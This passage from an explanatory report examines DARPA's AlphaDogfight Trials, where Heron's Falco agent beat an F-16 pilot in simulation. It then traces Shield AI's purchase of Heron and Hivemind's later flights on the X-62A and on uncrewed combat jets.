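The lack of physical strain, on the other hand, helped Banger. Price once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Banger survived longest in the fifth fight, by turning at 9 G for a prolonged period. In a real cockpit this would have exhausted him, because he would have had to tense his muscles and control his breathing to stay conscious.

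The restriction to guns is a more serious limit on what the result means. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an article for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Hunt points out that there were no missiles, radar or decoys, and neither side had to account for a wingman, fuel or rules of engagement. Falco only had to look five to ten seconds ahead, which Hunt calls almost a sure way to lose a real battle with several aircraft. He still defends the design, because a test with few variables is easier to interpret. Bassler also considered the simplified problem reasonable for an early experiment, though he thought future gun duels between two aircraft unlikely.

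Price was less willing to dismiss the dogfight. He said the Navy still trains for it constantly, and that tracking a target for a missile is not very different from tracking it for a gun. He was fairly confident that an AI could take a valid missile shot faster than he could, given the data his cockpit already showed him. The Trials included no missiles, so this is an expert's guess. Darcey said that adding friendly aircraft would be difficult. A human wingman would not make Falco's head-on passes, he said, and if Falco predicted that he would, it would respond badly.

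Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. If the opponents were evenly matched, a given side would win 5–0 about 3% of the time, and a side with a 55% chance in each fight would do so 5% of the time. The score alone therefore shows little more than that Falco was the favourite. The count of 15 gun attacks to none is better evidence of a wide gap, at least against Banger. *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so that other pilots could try.

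The rules gave Banger one advantage by barring the agents from learning during the event, while he could study Falco's earlier matches and change his approach between fights. But ten minutes of combat gave him little time to adapt. A longer series might have helped him more, because a fixed policy cannot adjust when a pilot finds a weakness in it. Scharre describes how professional poker players found situations that the AI program Libratus handled badly, until its developers improved it overnight. He also notes that game-playing agents often perform poorly after small changes to the rules. Banger delayed Falco in the fifth fight by changing tactics, but he never found a tactic that let him shoot back.

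### What DARPA wanted, and what pilots concluded

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the match "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, thought this was an oversimplification and expected the result to encourage useful research. But he agreed that the match did not show that algorithms could replace pilots, and Cummings considered this kind of development work critical, though she wanted much harder tests.

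DARPA had partly answered the charge in advance. Tim Grayson, who directed the office responsible for the programme, said the agency chose dogfighting because it is a closed problem that an algorithm can learn well. Javorsek told DARPA's news service that the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated fight. He had said that the Trials were about trust, whether the human or the machine won. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* similarly describes dogfighting as the main test scenario for later flights but "not the end goal".

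By that standard the match had some success. Banger said he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine control and its ability to achieve kills. He would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him against a single enemy. Price wrote that he was ready to invite AI into the cockpit. He admired Falco's gunnery, how it managed its speed and height, and how it sustained hard turns. These are the opinions of two pilots, who endorsed specific skills but did not say they would hand over a mission.

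DARPA officials were less consistent about how much the Trials had established. Justin Mock, a commentator on the broadcast, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the result was not definitive and applied to one specific scenario. Javorsek told reporters that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Yet David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the competition by declaring its tools ready for designers of weapons systems. In March 2021 Javorsek told a defence conference that it was "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. He may be right, but the Trials could not test that claim because nobody in them flew with AI assistance.

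## The sale to Shield AI and what passed into Hivemind

After the Trials, Heron wanted to move its algorithms out of the simulator and onto small drones. Pat Host reported in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Darcey also hoped for a larger part in Skyborg. Until then, Heron had only a minor Skyborg subcontract, through APL.

Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron planned to buy cheap delta-wing drones, two or three feet across, "because we are going to crash them". The drones would carry no radar. Heron would feed each one the position of an imaginary opponent, in the same form that Falco had received in the simulator, and see whether the agent could keep control of a real aircraft. Heron would then replace the exact data with something more realistic, find out where the agent failed and fix it. The order made sense because Heron could attribute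 a crash on an early flight to the flying rather than a faulty sensor.

Falco also had no way to take instructions from people. Darcey thought that imitation learning, in which an agent learns from examples of human behaviour, might help it anticipate a human wingman. He did not want pilots to end up like the players of the video game Dota 2 who had teamed up with OpenAI's program and felt they were solving a puzzle, because they had to work out what it needed them to do.

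Heron had also applied to join ACE, and by July 2021 it had a place. In The War Zone's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In “Digital Dogfights” Headed For L-39*, the company confirmed that it would put its software into an L-39, a small jet trainer, for the programme's last phase. Heron also reported that its AI had flown fixed-wing drones more than 70 times, performing hard manoeuvres and following virtual waypoints.

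### The purchase

Shield AI announced on 22 July 2021 that it had bought Heron, and it kept the firm as a wholly owned division with Darcey as general manager. Selinger (2021) reported that Heron had about 40 employees and Shield AI more than 200, and that Heron's founders were the sellers. The companies did not disclose the price.

In Shield AI's announcement, Darcey said the larger company would help Heron get its AI pilot onto a next-generation fighter and onto drones sooner. Shield AI stood out to him because it already had an AI pilot that worked without GPS or communications and had been proven in combat operations. Ryan Tseng, Shield AI's chief executive, called Heron's agent the most advanced AI pilot for fighters in the United States. He said that China was "already showing comparable results", and that the United States therefore had to use Heron's work in programmes such as Next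 Generation Air Dominance, the Air Force's project for its next fighter.

The Chinese results came from the Chinese military's media. Overt Defense's *AlphaDogfight Trial Winner Heron Systems Acquired By Shield AI* (2021) traced them to reports that Chinese pilots were training against AI opponents in simulators, and The War Zone added that the pilots regularly lost. That sounds like the AlphaDogfight result, but the Chinese and American agents never flew against each other. Tseng, whose company sells AI pilots, also had a commercial reason to stress the comparison.

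Six days after the Heron announcement, Shield AI (2021) said it had agreed to buy Martin UAV, which made the V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands on its tail and can stay up for 11 hours. The V-BAT gave Shield AI a bigger aircraft of its own to run Hivemind on. Heron brought no aircraft, and Shield AI said it was buying the company to strengthen Hivemind for next-generation fighters and "Group 5" drones, the Pentagon's largest class.

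Ryan Tseng later described both deals as steps in "climbing the aviation food chain". In CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), an interview at a Washington think tank, he said Shield AI had started with quadcopters partly because nobody would give it the keys to a jet. Heron's work on jets was already at the top of the chain. (He dated both purchases to 2020, a year too early.)

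### Hivemind before Heron

Hivemind was originally the software inside Nova, a quadcopter that explores buildings. According to Overt Defense, US special operations forces had used Nova in the Middle East since the winter of 2018 to look inside buildings before sending anyone in. GPS and radio are unreliable behind concrete walls, so the drone had to map the rooms, work out where it was and decide where to go next by itself.

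In July 2021 Shield AI listed Hivemind's main ingredients as path planning, mapping, computer vision and state estimation (calculating an aircraft's own position and motion from its sensors). It said Hivemind combined these with reinforcement learning and simulation. How much of Hivemind's reinforcement learning predated the purchase of Heron is unclear. Shield AI said the purchase would "enhance" its existing reinforcement learning skills, but gave no examples of those skills.

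Nova and Falco had almost opposite strengths. Most of Hivemind's listed functions helped an aircraft determine its position and surroundings. Falco received all of that information as exact numbers and only had to decide how to fly. This difference gave Shield AI good reason to want Heron, but it also means that much of Hivemind's later record did not come from dogfighting work. The V-BAT has flown more than 170 missions in Ukraine without GPS, and Ryan Tseng told CSIS that Shield AI used what it had learned from its quadcopters to tackle the problem of flying without GPS.

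### Staff and contracts

"Heron was folded into Hivemind" could mean that Heron's people joined the work, that Shield AI took over Heron's contracts, that it kept using Heron's training methods, or that Heron's code and trained networks went into the product. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

The purchase brought Heron's roughly 40 employees into Shield AI, at least at first. The announcements did not specify how many would stay or which of them would work on Hivemind. Chris Graham, whom Shield AI credits as a lead AI developer on its later F-16 work, previously worked for Volvo's truck business, and his company biography does not mention Heron. He was one engineer in a larger team, so his background does little to show whether former Heron employees contributed to that work.

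The contracts are better documented. Heron said in July 2021 that it was preparing an aircraft for ACE. In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory listed the programme's industry partners as Calspan, Cubic, EpiSci, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI, Heron's new owner. Heron was no longer listed. Its place almost certainly passed to Shield AI, and a government source as well as the companies' own statements support this. EpiSci and Lockheed Martin had competed against Heron in the Trials.

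### Training methods

*Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's account of its F-16 work, describes training that closely resembles Falco's. Agents learned by reinforcement in simulated dogfights, and an "evolving opponent league" matched the best of them against increasingly capable adversaries. Shield AI said its agents completed millions of dogfights a day. If a fight lasts 30 seconds, Falco's reported four billion steps in five weeks come to about 380,000 fights a day, less than a fifth of the later system's rate.

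The resemblance is consistent with Heron's methods having survived, but it is weak evidence. DeepMind had made league training well known before the Trials, and Lockheed Martin also trained against a varied pool of opponents. The only account of Shield AI's training comes from the company itself, which did not credit Heron with the league.

Shield AI's approach also differed from Heron's. Darcey had credited Falco's win to learning everything in a single process. In The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), Shield AI said that fighter pilots first break a mission into tasks and set objectives, which the company uses to build the rewards. Its engineers then combine hand-written rules with reinforcement learning, which the company said it does because pilots find the result easier to understand. In this respect, the method is closer than Heron's to the hybrid designs that Falco beat.

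### Code, and whether Falco itself ever flew

Shield AI bought Heron's proprietary training framework along with the company. Whether any of that code runs in Hivemind is unknown. When The Aviationist asked how Shield AI had developed and tested its agents for the F-16 flights, the company described its general process but declined to give more detail about the agents.

There is also no public evidence that Falco's own network ever controlled a real aircraft. Heron's 70 drone flights come closest, but Heron credited them to its "AI technology", not to Falco, and Falco had not trained to follow waypoints. The network had also learned how an F-16 responds to its controls, and a drone with a three-foot wingspan responds very differently. Heron most likely trained new networks for its drones, perhaps with the same tools.

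Brandon Tseng (2026), the other Tseng brother at Shield AI, said in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* that the company needed three years before an AI pilot of its own flew the F-16. The first flights were in December 2022, only 17 months after it bought Heron. Three years before those flights, Heron was between its first two Trials. Tseng may therefore have counted Heron's work on the contest as the start of Shield AI's F-16 project, though he may simply have rounded up or shared his brother's mistake about the date of the deal.

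He also said that about 90% of what Shield AI builds carries over from one aircraft to the next. He gave the examples of 120 days to prepare an AI pilot for the Firejet, a small jet drone, and less than two weeks for a one-way attack drone. Such savings would come mostly from shared software around the agent, so they do not imply that a network trained for one aircraft can fly another.

### The X-62A flights

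ACE's best-known flights used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to imitate how other aircraft handle. The programme flew it 21 times with AI agents between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against crewed F-16s over Edwards Air Force Base in California in 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this work. The Aviationist reported that, in one four-week period, the team refined up to eight million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, in each agent. Nobody has claimed that any of these agents started as a copy of Falco, and changes on this scale would soon have made such a copy different from the original.

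Agents from several organisations, including Shield AI, flew the X-62A. Shield AI says DARPA chose it alone for the programme's final phase. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* records that the Air Force's own researchers also flew their agents on the X-62A before moving to an uncrewed jet. Ryan Tseng lists the first dogfight among Shield AI's achievements. The Air Force Research Laboratory's account confirms that the company took part in the dogfights, but it does not specify which agent flew which fight, so it does not confirm that a Shield AI agent flew the first. Shield AI also says its agent was among those that flew the X-62A in May 2024 with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board.

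The rules were much stricter than in the Trials. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch off the AI, though they never had to do so during the dogfights. According to Shield AI, a fight had to stop if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. In the Trials' simulator, the floor had been 1,000 feet and there was no minimum separation.

The programme began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. Falco typically got much closer. Under the Trials' scoring, a perfect head-on pass at that speed does 0.71 damage if the attacker holds its aim down to 500 feet, but only 0.11 if it breaks off at 2,000, so Falco's favourite tactic would have lost most of its value.

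Shield AI's agent seems to have had a similar tendency to close in. Pilots on early flights found it too aggressive as it approached for a gun shot, and recommended a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Shield AI's engineers built the rule into training and reported immediate gains in precision and safety, but gave no figures. Before going ahead with a flight, the company also expected agents to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive.

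### From gun duels to formations

Shield AI now works on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force chooses the aircraft and the software separately and sets a common standard for connecting them, so that it can replace one without the other. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reported the company's selection in February 2026. Later that month, Shield AI announced Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A, a jet built by the defence company Anduril. Hivemind handled changes to its mission during the flight.

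A production contract followed. Halldale Group's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* reported in July that the contract covers the behaviour of several uncrewed aircraft working together under human supervision. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight in early October.

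Then, on 26 October, Hivemind flew several of the uncrewed jets in formation. The date comes from Shield AI, as reported by Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs In Formation*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that the aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see the enemy and use sensors and missiles instead.

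| | Falco, August 2020 | X-62A, 2023 | Uncrewed jets, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulator | Real flight | Real flight |
| Aircraft under AI control | One | One | Several, in formation |
| Distance from the enemy | Up to 3,000 feet for a shot | Within sight, at least 1,000 feet apart | Beyond visual range |
| Human role | None during the fight | Safety pilots on board | Supervision, under the July contract |

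Falco's task required very fine aim from a single aircraft for a few seconds at a time. Beyond visual range, an aircraft has to detect its opponent, judge how far each side's missiles can reach, decide when to fire and when to turn away, and coordinate with its partners. Falco was not trained to do any of this. ACE had started to move in this direction before Shield AI bought Heron. The War Zone reported that the program's first phase, in early 2021, simulated two aircraft against one and added a missile. Falco's training method could carry over to the newer task, but the skill that won the Trials could not. Carrying out a tactic in a test is also easier than beating an opponent with it.

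Early on at Heron, Darcey had planned to begin by flying a real drone against an imaginary opponent. Shield AI's recent work includes a close parallel, though this is a common way to test aircraft. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aircraft development command, reported that Hivemind had flown two BQM-177A target jets in a scenario with a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated enemies.

### Reinforcement learning in Hivemind today

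Falco relied entirely on reinforcement learning, but Hivemind uses it as one technique among several. Shield AI told The Aviationist in 2024 that it also used rules of thumb, decision trees and other kinds of machine learning. For the Navy's jets, Shield AI said it built tactics for groups of aircraft on a foundation of basic behaviours, using hand-written expert systems and reinforcement learning. In 2025 the company wrote that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

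Hivemind has also become a broader product. In *Shield AI acquires post-mission analysis tool to strengthen its autonomy systems*, Cushman distinguishes Shield AI's business of installing autonomy on customers' aircraft from Hivemind Enterprise, a development kit customers can use to build their own autonomy. An agent like Falco would be only one of the things they could build with it.

Shield AI has not made public how much of Hivemind's behaviour on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is learned and how much is hand-written. Its *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026) says that Hivemind can avoid or engage moving obstacles, respond to the unexpected and carry out tactics with other aircraft, but does not mention reinforcement learning. A trained network may have chosen the formation's tactics in October, or engineers may have written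 them.
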